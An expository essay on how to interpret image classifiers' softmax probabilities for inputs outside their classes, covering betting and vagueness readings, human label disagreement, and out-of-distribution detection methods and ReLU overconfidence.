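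This calculation also shows that a critic should call the softmax output false if it is taken as a claim about the animal, and empty only if it is taken as a comparison. "This animal is a dog" is plainly false of a giraffe, so it meets de Finetti's condition, and if 70% is the probability that the animal is a dog, it is wrong. Nothing could verify the comparative claim that the animal is a dog, assuming it is either a dog or a cat. Flaminio and colleagues give the value 0 to statements that no reachable state of information would decide. That is reasonable as a price, because a ticket that can never pay out is worth nothing. On this scheme, "a cat, assuming it is one or the other" would be worth 0 as well.

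It is unclear whether it makes sense to assign a 70% probability to the dog–wolf hybrid being a dog. Epistemicists hold that "dog" has a sharp boundary which nobody can locate. They treat vagueness as a form of ignorance, so 70% can be the probability that the hybrid falls on the dog side. Supervaluationists hold that "the hybrid is a dog" has no truth value, because it is true on some acceptable ways of making the word precise and false on others. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer denies that the usual probability calculations apply to such cases. Suppose the hybrid is also a borderline case of "large", and someone has 50% confidence that it is a dog and 50% that it is large. If the two are independent, ordinary probability gives 25% for "it is a dog and it is large". Schiffer holds that confidence in the combination should be no lower than in either part, so it stays at 50%. An engineer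 who multiplies or averages network outputs therefore assumes either that Schiffer is wrong about those outputs or that the pictures show no borderline cases.

A more practical account lets the boundary of a vague word vary, which gives a probability that the word applies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this with "tall", drawing the threshold for tallness from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man is tall is then the probability that his height exceeds the threshold, which is 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm.

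The same can be done for hybrids. Suppose annotators disagree about how much dog ancestry makes an animal a dog, and their thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. An animal with 55% dog ancestry then exceeds the threshold of 69% of annotators, so "70% dog" is nearly correct. The giraffe has no dog ancestry, which puts it five standard deviations below the average threshold. About three annotators in ten million would call it a dog, and presumably as few would call it a cat. This theory therefore supports an output of 70% for a vague case but not for the giraffe.

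### Other jobs for the number

Someone who wants to keep the 70% can accept all of this and say that the number doesn't describe what the animal is. They would then need to explain what else it means and how to check it.

| Reading | What "70% dog" means for a giraffe | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 70% of people who must press "cat" or "dog" press "dog" | Ask many people and count |
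| Resemblance | The picture is more like dogs than like cats | Ask people which pictures are more dog-like |
| Decision | Act as if the animal were probably a dog | Add up the costs of acting that way |
| Bet | A ticket that pays $1 for a dog is worth 70 cents, with a refund if the animal is neither | Count only the animals that turn out to be cats or dogs |

The best data on forced choices come from Peterson and colleagues, who asked 2,571 people to label the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. The pictures are small and blurry enough to cause some disagreement. Each person saw 200 of them and clicked one of ten labels for each. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 choices, or about 51 per picture. Peterson and colleagues treat the share of people choosing each label as a better estimate of p(y|x) than a single official label. If 70% of 51 people choose "dog", the margin of error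 is about 13 percentage points either way, so even this large dataset allows only a rough check of a network's output for any one picture.

People largely agree on how to label most ordinary pictures. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more than 80% of the CIFAR-10H pictures had label uncertainty scores below 0.1, which suggests that a single label was adequate for most of them.

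Peterson and colleagues also trained eight kinds of network on the shares of people who chose each label, and compared them with the same networks trained on a single label per picture. The average cross-entropy fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on other CIFAR-10 pictures and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far, although accuracy on ImageNet-Far rose only from 49.4% to 51.4%. Learning how people disagree about familiar pictures evidently made the networks much less confident in their mistakes on zebras and ibexes. The results don't show that the outputs predict how people would disagree about a zebra, because the scoring used the assigned labels and nobody asked people to choose.

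Some evidence on what people do when no label fits comes from generated images that look like patterns or static to people but that networks label with great confidence. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to choose labels for such images and concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify them. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. When people chose among 48 labels, they picked the network's label about 10% of the time, against 2% by chance. For most images, their choices were spread fairly evenly over the labels.

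Dujmović and colleagues then varied the labels people could choose from. A network labels one of their images "volcano", and the image contains a fluorescent orange curve. They offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which are all objects that can contain a similar curve. Across ten images with competing labels like these, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When the other three labels were random, agreement was 49.8%. The network's confidence was above 99% with all 1,000 of its labels available.

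So people's forced choices do give the network's output something to match, but those choices depend partly on which labels are offered. The images in these experiments were also built to fool networks, whereas a giraffe photograph is not, and it is easy to recognise. People might settle on a shared way of guessing, such as pressing "dog" for any large animal. They would then agree closely about a giraffe without any of them believing it was a dog.

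Asking which class an input resembles does not assume that one of the labels is true. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked people such questions. In one experiment, people saw two nearly identical versions of a picture that did not show a cat and were asked which was more like a cat. The experimenters had changed the pixels of one version slightly to raise networks' scores for "cat", and had added a mirror image of the same changes to the other version. They ran the same test with dogs, birds and bottles. People chose the version with the higher network score 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and larger changes had a larger effect. People can evidently answer such questions when the label is false, and network outputs carry a little information about their answers.

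Comparisons like these can rank giraffe photographs by how dog-like they are, but they can't show that the right number for one is 70% rather than 80%, because any rescaling that preserves the ranking fits people's judgments equally well. Softmax also gives only relative resemblance, because it discards the overall level of the logits. A fox that looks a lot like both of the classifier's classes and a giraffe that looks like neither can therefore both get 70% dog.

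We can also judge an output by the decisions it leads to. Suppose a house has a dog door that opens when p(dog) is at least 60% and a cat flap that opens when p(cat) is at least 60%. The owner wants both to stay shut for a giraffe. A p(dog) of 70% opens the dog door, but any value between 40% and 60% keeps both shut, and all of these values are equally good. If the owner lowers both thresholds to 40%, every possible output opens at least one door, because p(dog) and p(cat) add up to one and can't both be below 40%. By this standard, which outputs are acceptable depends on the thresholds, and for some thresholds no output is acceptable.

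### A bet with a refund

De Finetti's account of conditional statements may be the most natural way to read a softmax output. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger explain in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (2020) that de Finetti compared "if A, then C" to a bet on C that is called off if A is false. The bettor wins if A and C are both true and loses if A is true and C is false. When A is false, the conditional itself is neither true nor false.

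Let A be "the animal is a cat or a dog" and C be "the animal is a dog". A ticket costs 70 cents, pays a dollar for a dog and nothing for a cat, and comes with a refund if the animal is neither. The expected gain in dollars is

p(dog) × 0.30 − p(cat) × 0.70

A bettor who can see only one corner of the photograph, showing a patch of tan hide, might think there is a 90% chance that the animal is a giraffe, 7% that it is a dog and 3% that it is a cat. At a price of 70 cents, the expected gain from betting on "dog" is 0.07 × 0.30 − 0.03 × 0.70 = 0, so the price is fair. The 90% doesn't affect the price because the bet is refunded if the animal is a giraffe. If "70% dog" is read as this kind of price, it is compatible with near certainty that the animal is a giraffe, and it no longer seems absurd that softmax outputs add up to one.

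Once the bettor sees the whole giraffe, p(dog) and p(cat) are both zero, so the expected gain is zero whether the price is one cent, 70 or 99. Every price is therefore fair, which is the betting version of the 0/0 problem. To check the network on this reading, we would collect the pictures for which it outputs 70%, drop those that show neither animal, and count the dogs among the rest. Giraffes are dropped, so the network could return anything for recognisable ones without affecting the result.

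Some conditionals deserve full confidence even when their condition is false. Égré and colleagues give the example "If Mary is in Paris, then Mary is in France", which holds even if Mary is in Berlin. "If this is a spaniel, it is a dog" deserves full confidence even when the picture shows a giraffe, because the meanings of the words guarantee it. They don't guarantee "If this is a cat or a dog, it is a dog". On the betting reading, the output is therefore meaningful for pictures that might show a cat or a dog, but not for pictures that clearly show neither, as the critic says.

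### A model of how pictures get left out

*Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021) connects the missing label to how people assemble training sets. The creators of CIFAR-10 told their annotators that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly excluding one, and then checked every label. The creators of ImageNet required several annotators to agree. Pictures without a clear class therefore tend to be missing from training sets because the curation process removed them.

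The model reduces this filtering to a vote. S annotators label a picture independently, and each has the same probability p_y of choosing the label y. If all of them choose the same label, the picture goes into the dataset with that label. If they disagree, the picture gets the label "undefined" and stays out. The chance that all S choose y is p_y multiplied by itself S times, so

p(undefined) = 1 − Σ_y (p_y)^S

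If three annotators independently choose between two labels, each with probability 0.5, the probability that they don't all agree is 1 − (0.125 + 0.125) = 0.75. This probability is zero when one label is certain and greatest when all labels are equally likely.

| One annotator's probabilities | Chance of "undefined", S = 3 | Chance of "undefined", S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
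| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and Aitchison's example of a picture with no class is a radio that an annotator must label as a cat or a dog. They call this question "fundamentally nonsensical" and say the only reasonable response is to choose at random. The annotator isn't unsure how cat-like the radio is, and more knowledge would not make the choice less random, so they classify this uncertainty as aleatoric. In their model, the network's output is the probability that a single annotator would choose each label. This is the forced-choice reading, and it makes the output testable. An output of "70% dog" implies a 63% chance that three annotators would not all agree, which can be checked by having three annotators label many pictures that get this output.

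The formula doesn't make a network return spread-out probabilities for radios. Wang and Aitchison trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane, with no undefined examples. Its predictions were very confident almost everywhere except near the boundary between the classes, so the formula marked nearly the whole plane as having a well-defined class. After they added 2,000 undefined points to the training data, the network also treated regions away from the two classes as undefined.

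For pictures, they used small versions of ImageNet pictures as substitutes for those that the creators of CIFAR-10 had thrown away. They trained a Bayesian network, which averages the outputs of several plausible networks, to give these substitutes a high probability of "undefined". The entropy of its output then separated CIFAR-10 pictures from five kinds of foreign input with AUROCs between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for a Bayesian network trained without the substitutes. The foreign inputs were two kinds of noise, artificial blobs, textures and house numbers, so the test included no unseen animals. The substitutes are also imperfect, because ImageNet has many aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that fit CIFAR-10's labels. Unless somebody removes these pictures, the network learns to treat some real dogs as "undefined".

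The model explains why training sets contain so few doubtful pictures more convincingly than it explains what makes a class undefined. A blurred photo of a cat that divides annotators evenly gets the same 0.75 as a photo of a radio, although the cat photo has a correct label and the cat's owner knows it. Wang and Aitchison recognize this difference in principle when they contrast their problem with medical systems that refer hard cases to an expert, where a right answer exists and the expert may find it. But their formula depends only on the annotators' probabilities, which can be the same whether the class is unknown or undefined.

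The number of annotators matters too. A picture with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a 14% chance of being undefined with three annotators and a 40% chance with the ten that Wang and Aitchison use. Whether an animal has a class surely can't depend on how many people label its picture. Wang and Aitchison add an adjustable constant to the formula to correct for the overall rate of undefined pictures, which addresses the practical problem but not the conceptual one.

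A larger gap in the model is its assumption that annotators choose at random when no label fits, as with the giraffe. If they instead share a habit of guessing "dog" for a giraffe, and each does so with probability 0.95, all three will choose "dog" 86% of the time and the giraffe will enter the dataset as a dog. If they can reject the picture, as CIFAR-10's annotators apparently could, all three will agree that it is neither a cat nor a dog. The giraffe will then stay out of the dataset, but the formula won't identify its class as missing, because it does so only when annotators disagree.

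## Whether the right answer is equal probability for every class

Many researchers who build detectors think a cat-or-dog classifier should output 50% cat and 50% dog for a giraffe. On this view, a network with 1,000 classes should give each of them 0.1%. Wang and Aitchison's model of annotators' votes also supports equal probabilities, because in that model a picture is most likely to be "undefined" when all labels are equally likely.

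### Deriving it from a mixture

The clearest derivation is the mixture of Meinke and Hein, which averages the network's own answer with a uniform one, 1/M for each of the M classes, according to how likely the picture is to come from the task. Bayes' theorem gives that probability:

p(in|x) = p(x|in) p(in) / [p(x|in) p(in) + p(x|out) p(out)]

The uniform answer gets the remaining weight. Suppose the network returns 98% dog and 2% cat for the giraffe, and there is a 1% chance that the picture came from the task. Then

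p(dog|x) = 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

p(cat|x) = 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

Nearly all of this answer comes from the 0.5 that Meinke and Hein chose for outside pictures. If they had chosen 70% dog instead, the same arithmetic would have given 70.3%. The derivation shows how to combine a uniform answer with the network's own, but not that the uniform answer is correct.

The ratio p(out)/p(in), written λ, is also a choice. Meinke and Hein say it should in principle reflect how harmful overconfident predictions are, and they set it to 1. If an engineer raises λ because mistakes are harmful, rather than because out-of-distribution inputs are more frequent, the output partly reflects a decision about risk.

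### A guarantee far from the data

To compute p(in|x), Meinke and Hein model each density as a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps. They fit one model to the task's pictures and the other to 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They also force every bump in the outside model to be wider than every bump in the task model. Wide bumps fall off more slowly, so the ratio r = p(x|in)/p(x|out) shrinks towards zero as a picture moves away from all the training pictures. No class can then have a probability above

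(1/M) × [1 + (M − 1) × r/λ]

With two classes, λ = 1 and r = 0.01, the ceiling is 50.5%. It holds even if the underlying network returns 100% dog.

A second guarantee covers every picture in a region around a given one. For each of 200 images of random noise, Meinke and Hein computed the largest region in which their model provably gives no class more than 1.1 times its equal share of the probability. They then searched these regions for pictures that a network would classify with a confidence above the median for real pictures from the task. On all five datasets, the search succeeded for every noise image against networks trained with outlier exposure, but never against their own model.

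These guarantees cover inputs that are distant or noisy, and a giraffe photograph may be neither. It shares grass, sky and fur with many photographs of pets, and whether r is small for it depends on how well two sets of Gaussian bumps separate giraffes from pets. When the task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of the other classes in CIFAR-100, the guaranteed model had an AUROC of 0.942, slightly below outlier exposure's 0.953. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) replaces the densities with a second network that estimates p(in|x) directly and has proven limits on how far small changes to a foreign picture can raise that estimate. If someone makes such changes to raise the classifier's confidence, the second network still keeps the output close to uniform.

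### Training towards the same target

Outlier exposure reaches the uniform answer by a simpler route. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, collect foreign pictures and train the classifier to return equal probabilities for them. With K classes, the loss is

L = average over task pictures of [−log q(y|x)] + w × average over foreign pictures of [−Σ_k (1/K) log q(k|x)]

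The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, weighted by w. When a cat-dog classifier is given a picture from outside the training distribution, this second cross-entropy is 0.69 if the output is 50/50, 1.12 if it is 88/12 and 2.31 if it is 99/1.

Hendrycks and colleagues set w to 0.5 for images and fine-tuned networks they had already trained in the usual way. For CIFAR-10, they drew the foreign pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images after removing those that appear in CIFAR. They used the highest class probability to detect other kinds of foreign input, and fine-tuning raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978.

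Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the best possible output under this loss is Meinke and Hein's mixture. For any one picture, the loss adds a cross-entropy against the task's labels, weighted by p(x|in), to a cross-entropy against the uniform distribution, weighted by w × p(x|out). That sum is lowest when the output equals the weighted average of the two targets. The same proof works for any second target. If engineers labelled their foreign pictures 70% dog and 30% cat, a perfectly trained network would return 70/30 for pictures that could only come from outside. A network that returns 50/50 for a giraffe has therefore learned the target its trainers chose, which is no evidence that equal probability is the right target.

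### Why someone might want 50/50

The oldest argument for equal probabilities is indifference. If nothing favours "cat" over "dog", the two should get the same probability. Hendrycks and colleagues give a related reason for low confidence, which is that pictures from outside the training distribution "do not have a class". This supports a low probability for every class, which isn't the same as an equal one. The difference is small with 1,000 classes, because equal probabilities give each class 0.1%, close to the correct value of zero, but with two classes they give each false label 50%.

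**Caution** gives a more exact argument. Suppose an opponent sees the classifier's output and then picks whichever label costs it most. An output of 88/12 can lose 2.12 in cross-entropy, while 50/50 never loses more than 0.69, and every other output has a worse worst case than that. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, build a classifier on this idea. Their opponent can choose any label probabilities that match certain averages in the training data. The best response is

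q(y|x) ∝ exp[(p_train(x)/p_use(x)) × s(y, x)]

where s(y, x) is a learned score for label y, and the fraction compares how common the picture is in training and in use. Say "dog" scores 4 points more than "cat". The output is 98% dog when the fraction is 1, 60% when it is 0.1 and 51% when it is 0.01. If the picture never occurs in training, it is exactly 50%.

This argument applies better to a cartoon dog than to a giraffe. Liu and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the rule relating pictures to labels is the same as in training, so the opponent's label could be the true one. For a giraffe, the list contains no true label to guard against. Even for the cartoon, 50/50 is a poor answer if the drawing is obviously a dog. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, the method can be so conservative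 that its predictions become uniform and uninformative.

The practical argument for equal probabilities is that they are easy to detect. Most photographs of cats and dogs get a confident output, so a program can flag foreign pictures by checking whether the highest probability is low. However, training a classifier to give equal probabilities for foreign pictures can lower its accuracy on ordinary ones, as *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes. The 50% also doesn't have to be the probability of anything, since any unusual output would work as a signal if everybody agreed on what it meant.

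### Terriers, poodles and spaniels

If a classifier gives every class equal probability, the probability it gives to "dog" depends on how finely the labels divide up the animals. With the labels "cat" and "dog", a giraffe has a probability of 1/2 of being a dog. With "cat", "terrier", "poodle" and "spaniel", that probability is 3/4, even though nobody has learned anything new about the giraffe. This is an old problem for the principle of indifference, and it arises for classifiers whenever one list of labels is more detailed than another.

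The probability that a uniform output gives to "dog" depends on how finely the labels divide dogs and cats, and this can affect what a system does. If a classifier with Li and Hoiem's 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds as labels gave each breed equal probability, it would give an image of static a 69% chance of being a dog, and a dog door that opens at 60% would open. An engineer could prevent this by giving dogs and cats half the probability each and dividing each half equally among the breeds. But each cat breed would then get a higher probability than each dog breed, and the engineer would need some reason to treat species, rather than breeds, as equally likely.

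Another objection is that a homeowner who sees 50/50 when the input is neither a dog nor a cat will reasonably think there is an even chance of a dog at the door. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare the mixture with adding a class for everything foreign. The same figures as before would then give 0.98% dog, 0.02% cat and 99% foreign, which can't be mistaken for an even chance of a dog. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with such a class detected foreign inputs less well, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference when they trained both kinds in the same way.

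### The letter B

Suppose a classifier trained to read the digits 0 to 9 is given a handwritten B. A uniform output assigns each digit 10%, but a B looks a lot like an 8 and hardly at all like a 2. If the B appears where the writer must have meant a digit, 8 is a sensible reading, and a uniform output loses the information that would support it.

Letters were also harder to separate from digits in Meinke and Hein's tests. Their digit classifier with outlier exposure separated digits from clothing, grey photographs and noise with AUROCs of at least 0.999, but from letters with only 0.958. Some letters are practically identical to digits, such as O and 0. Under the mixture, the answer for a picture of an O shouldn't be uniform, because the picture could easily have come from the task. The answer should be uniform only when the picture almost certainly came from elsewhere, however much it resembles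 one of the classes.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ignoring a foreign picture's resemblance to the known classes also harms detection. In its example, the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the foreign picture shows a school bus. After training with uniform targets, the network placed school buses closer to cats than to trucks. Wan and colleagues instead use a flattened version of the network's own output as the target, dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. If the bus has logits of 5 for truck and 1 for each of the others, softmax without this division gives truck 96%. With T = 4, the target is 58% truck, 21% cat and 21% dog. As T grows, the target approaches the uniform one. Training adjusts T along with the network.

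| Training set | Foreign pictures | FPR@95, uniform targets | FPR@95, resemblance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Near-OOD | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Far-OOD | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Wan and colleagues' targets did better in every row, so the uniform distribution isn't the best target even for detecting OOD inputs. It is less clear that resemblance explains the gain. Resemblance should matter most for near-OOD pictures, yet on CIFAR-100 the improvement there was only 0.6 points. Random soft labels, which carry no information about resemblance, lowered the far-OOD figure for CIFAR-100 to 50.2%, about half of the improvement that Wan and colleagues' targets achieved.

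### Class frequencies and the best constant answer

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, object to the uniform answer from another direction. They assume that a foreign picture is statistically independent of the labels on the list. Learning that the picture is a giraffe then changes nothing, and the probability of each label stays at its share of the training set:

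p(y|x) = p(y)

If the training set has 900 dogs and 100 cats, the classifier should output 90% dog and 10% cat for a giraffe. Equal probabilities are correct only when the classes are equally common in the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested matching the class frequencies when classes are unbalanced, though they found that uniform targets worked well enough on their data.

Class frequencies avoid the problem with terriers and poodles, because the breeds' shares still add up to 90% however finely someone divides the 900 dogs. But the answer now depends on how many dog photographs somebody happened to collect. It is also hard to see how the 90% describes the giraffe, since under the independence assumption it is just the chance that a randomly drawn training picture is a dog. The assumption also fails for the letter B if "label" means the digit a reader would choose.

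Jiang and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on a very unbalanced selection from ImageNet and changing the reference point of existing detectors from equal probabilities to the class frequencies. One detector, GradNorm, measures the size of the weight gradient for moving the network's output closer to uniform. Replacing the uniform distribution with the class frequencies raised its average AUROC from 0.713 to 0.761. For a detector based on the highest class probability, subtracting each class's frequency raised it only from 0.600 to 0.607. These results are evidence of where an unbalanced network's outputs tend to lie, which is useful for detection, but a 90% probability of dog would still be wrong for a giraffe.

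Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a more general candidate, the constant answer that would minimise average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. The outputs of trained networks often move towards this answer on unfamiliar pictures. With cross-entropy loss, it matches the class frequencies in the training data. For 900 dogs and 100 cats, always answering 90% dog gives an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%.

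The best constant output depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant action is to abstain. Abstaining is also the cautious behaviour one would want for an input far outside the training distribution, such as a giraffe.

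The best constant answer depends on the class frequencies. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. With 900 dogs and 100 cats, always answering "dog" earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, which beats abstaining, but it loses 4 points on every giraffe. The answer is optimal for pictures drawn from the training set, where one of the labels is always right, but there is no general reason it should suit pictures where neither label is right.

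### What the output is for

Engineers sometimes choose the target for foreign pictures for reasons unrelated to what the pictures show. *Open-Sampling* (2022) adds foreign pictures to an unbalanced training set and gives them mostly the labels of the rare classes to offset the imbalance. For example, balancing 900 dog pictures and 100 cat pictures with as few additions as possible would take 800 foreign pictures, all labelled "cat". The method can also move these labels closer to uniform. A giraffe labelled "cat" in this example would have a target of 0% dog, compared with 90% if the target matched the class frequencies and 50% under outlier exposure. Each of these targets can be reasonable for its purpose.

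| Use of the output | Suitable target | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flag pictures whose highest probability is low | Uniform, or a flattened resemblance | Someone reads 50% as the chance of a dog |
| Guess which pet stood before a broken camera | Class frequencies | The camera saw a giraffe |
| Read a badly written digit | Resemblance | The writer meant a letter |
| Choose an action with known costs | Expected reward of each action | The rewards assume that one label is right |
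| Balance an unbalanced training set | Extra weight on rare classes | Someone reads the labels as facts about the pictures |

Equal probabilities are sometimes the worse answer. Suppose a camera in a house photographs nine dogs for every cat, and a loose cable sometimes turns a picture into static. The correct label is still the animal that was standing there, but the static carries no information about which it was, so the classifier should output 90% dog. The same static from a random number generator would have no correct label, and nothing in the pixels would distinguish the two cases. An alarm should flag the static in both cases, but the output alone wouldn't reveal it, because 90% dog is also a fairly confident answer for an ordinary photograph of a dog.

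One set of probabilities can sometimes both flag an unfamiliar input and rank the classes. Meinke and Hein point out that their mixture never changes the order of the classes. If the network gives the letter B a 90% chance of being an 8, and the picture has a 1% chance of coming from the task, the mixture gives 8 a probability of 10.8% and gives 9.9% to any digit to which the network gave zero probability. An alarm can respond to the low maximum, while someone who needs a digit can still pick the 8. Reporting the 1% and the 90% separately would be clearer, and Meinke and Hein's model computes both. A network trained with outlier exposure learns only the final mixture, and the school bus that ended up nearer to cats than to trucks suggests that training doesn't reliably preserve such small differences.

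## What trained networks return far from their data

Most classifiers are trained without target outputs for images unlike their training data, so a cat-and-dog classifier's output for a picture of a giraffe depends on its architecture and the weights it learned from cats and dogs.

Two networks can fit the same pictures of cats and dogs and still differ sharply in their confidence far from those pictures, because of architecture alone. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for two kinds of network. A radial basis function network scores a picture by its distance from each training picture, and every contribution to the score fades to zero with distance. Suppose the gap between the logits for "dog" and "cat" is at most 10 × exp(−r²), where r is the distance to the nearest training picture.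 Then neither class can get more than about 55% at r = 2, or about 50.03% at r = 3. ReLU networks, which are far more common, instead approach 100% for a single class as the distance grows.

### Why confidence grows along a ray

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Each hidden unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies ReLU, so at any moment the unit is either off or on. As long as no unit switches, the whole network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants. The switching points divide the space of inputs into regions with flat sides, and within one region the logit for class k is

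z_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

where v_k holds one weight for every pixel value and a_k is a constant. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise affine.

Multiplying every pixel of a picture x by a growing number α moves the input along a ray that starts at the all-black picture and passes through x. The network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and come back. After a finite number of crossings, the ray therefore enters a region that it never leaves.

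From there on, every logit is a straight line in α, with slope v_k · x. The class with the largest slope overtakes the others and its lead grows without limit, so its softmax probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights v_k in the same region. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

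Suppose the logit for "dog" grows by 0.3 per unit of distance and the logit for "cat" by 0.1, with both constants zero.

| Distance | Logit for dog | Logit for cat | Gap | p(dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Nothing dog-like has entered the picture between the first distance and the last. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 only delays the result, so that 0.99995 comes at a distance of 500. Meinke and Hein show the effect for two classes of points in a plane, where an ordinary network was overconfident everywhere except very close to the boundary between the classes. (Bayesian methods can reduce this overconfidence.)

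The straight-line stage need not be far from the training data, since *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* finds that ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. The theorem doesn't cover GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many newer networks use. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested small networks that had learned the curve y = x² between −3 and 3. Of 15 GELU networks, 14 grew without limit in both directions. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other, but these networks combined units with positive weights, which grew in one direction, and units with negative weights, which grew in the other. The networks predicted a number rather than a class, but if a classifier's logits grew in this way at different rates, they would also drive softmax towards certainty.

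Growing confidence can be correct. A classifier that separates fevers from normal temperatures should become more certain as the reading rises. Rocha and colleagues illustrate the general point with the function |x|, which consists of two straight lines. A ReLU network trained on both sides of the bend extrapolates the function with almost no error because it continues those lines. But a classifier trained on cats and dogs has no correct way to extend its rule to a giraffe, since both labels are false.

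### What pixel limits change

Pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1. If the brightest pixel in a photograph is 0.8, multiplying the photograph by more than 1.25 takes it outside the range of valid pictures. In the example above, multiplying by 1.25 from a starting distance of 1 would raise p(dog) from 55% to 56%. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily high confidence needs an unbounded set of inputs, so their theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

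In one experiment, researchers scaled up each of a set of random noise images until a trained network's confidence, its highest class probability, reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values. On each dataset, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%.

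Clipping the pixel values at 1 moves a picture off the ray, so the theorem doesn't explain this result. At a factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 becomes 1, so about 88% of the values are at the maximum. The networks were almost certain about pictures that were mostly white. Pixel limits prevent inputs from being infinitely far from the data, but they evidently don't prevent confident, meaningless predictions.

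Some inputs have no such limits. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to networks that predict a disease score from a brain scan and a time. The scan's brightness is bounded, but the time can be arbitrarily late. The paper reports that the limiting behaviour it studies can appear only a few years beyond the times in the data given to the model.

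Changing the architecture can stop the growth. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard size, so multiplying them all by 100 has almost no effect on later layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that one such layer keeps the outputs of infinitely wide, fully connected networks bounded at any distance from the data, whatever the training set. But bounded logits can still give confident answers, since with two classes a gap of 5 between the logits gives a probability of 99.3%.

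### Confidence on actual foreign pictures

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on ordinary foreign pictures, without any scaling.

| Training set | New pictures from the same source | Foreign pictures, by dataset | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 49% to 82% | 46% |
| House numbers | 98% | 72% to 73% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 74% to 80% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 53% to 59% | 61% |

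The networks were less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, but much more confident than if they had assigned every class the same probability. That probability would be 10% with ten classes and 1% with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

Training a network to be less confident on one kind of unfamiliar input can leave its confidence on another kind unchanged. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to return equal probabilities on noise, including noise images altered to raise its confidence as much as possible. Its average confidence fell from 83% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other animals and objects. A giraffe is more like those photographs than like noise, so a network can pass every test on noise and still return 88% dog for the giraffe.

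### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang and colleagues found evidence that outputs often drift towards the best constant answer, which for an ordinary classifier is the class frequencies. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data but kept the same set of labels. These included noisy or blurred pictures, sketches and artworks, new subclasses of known classes, skin images from another country and product reviews by other users.

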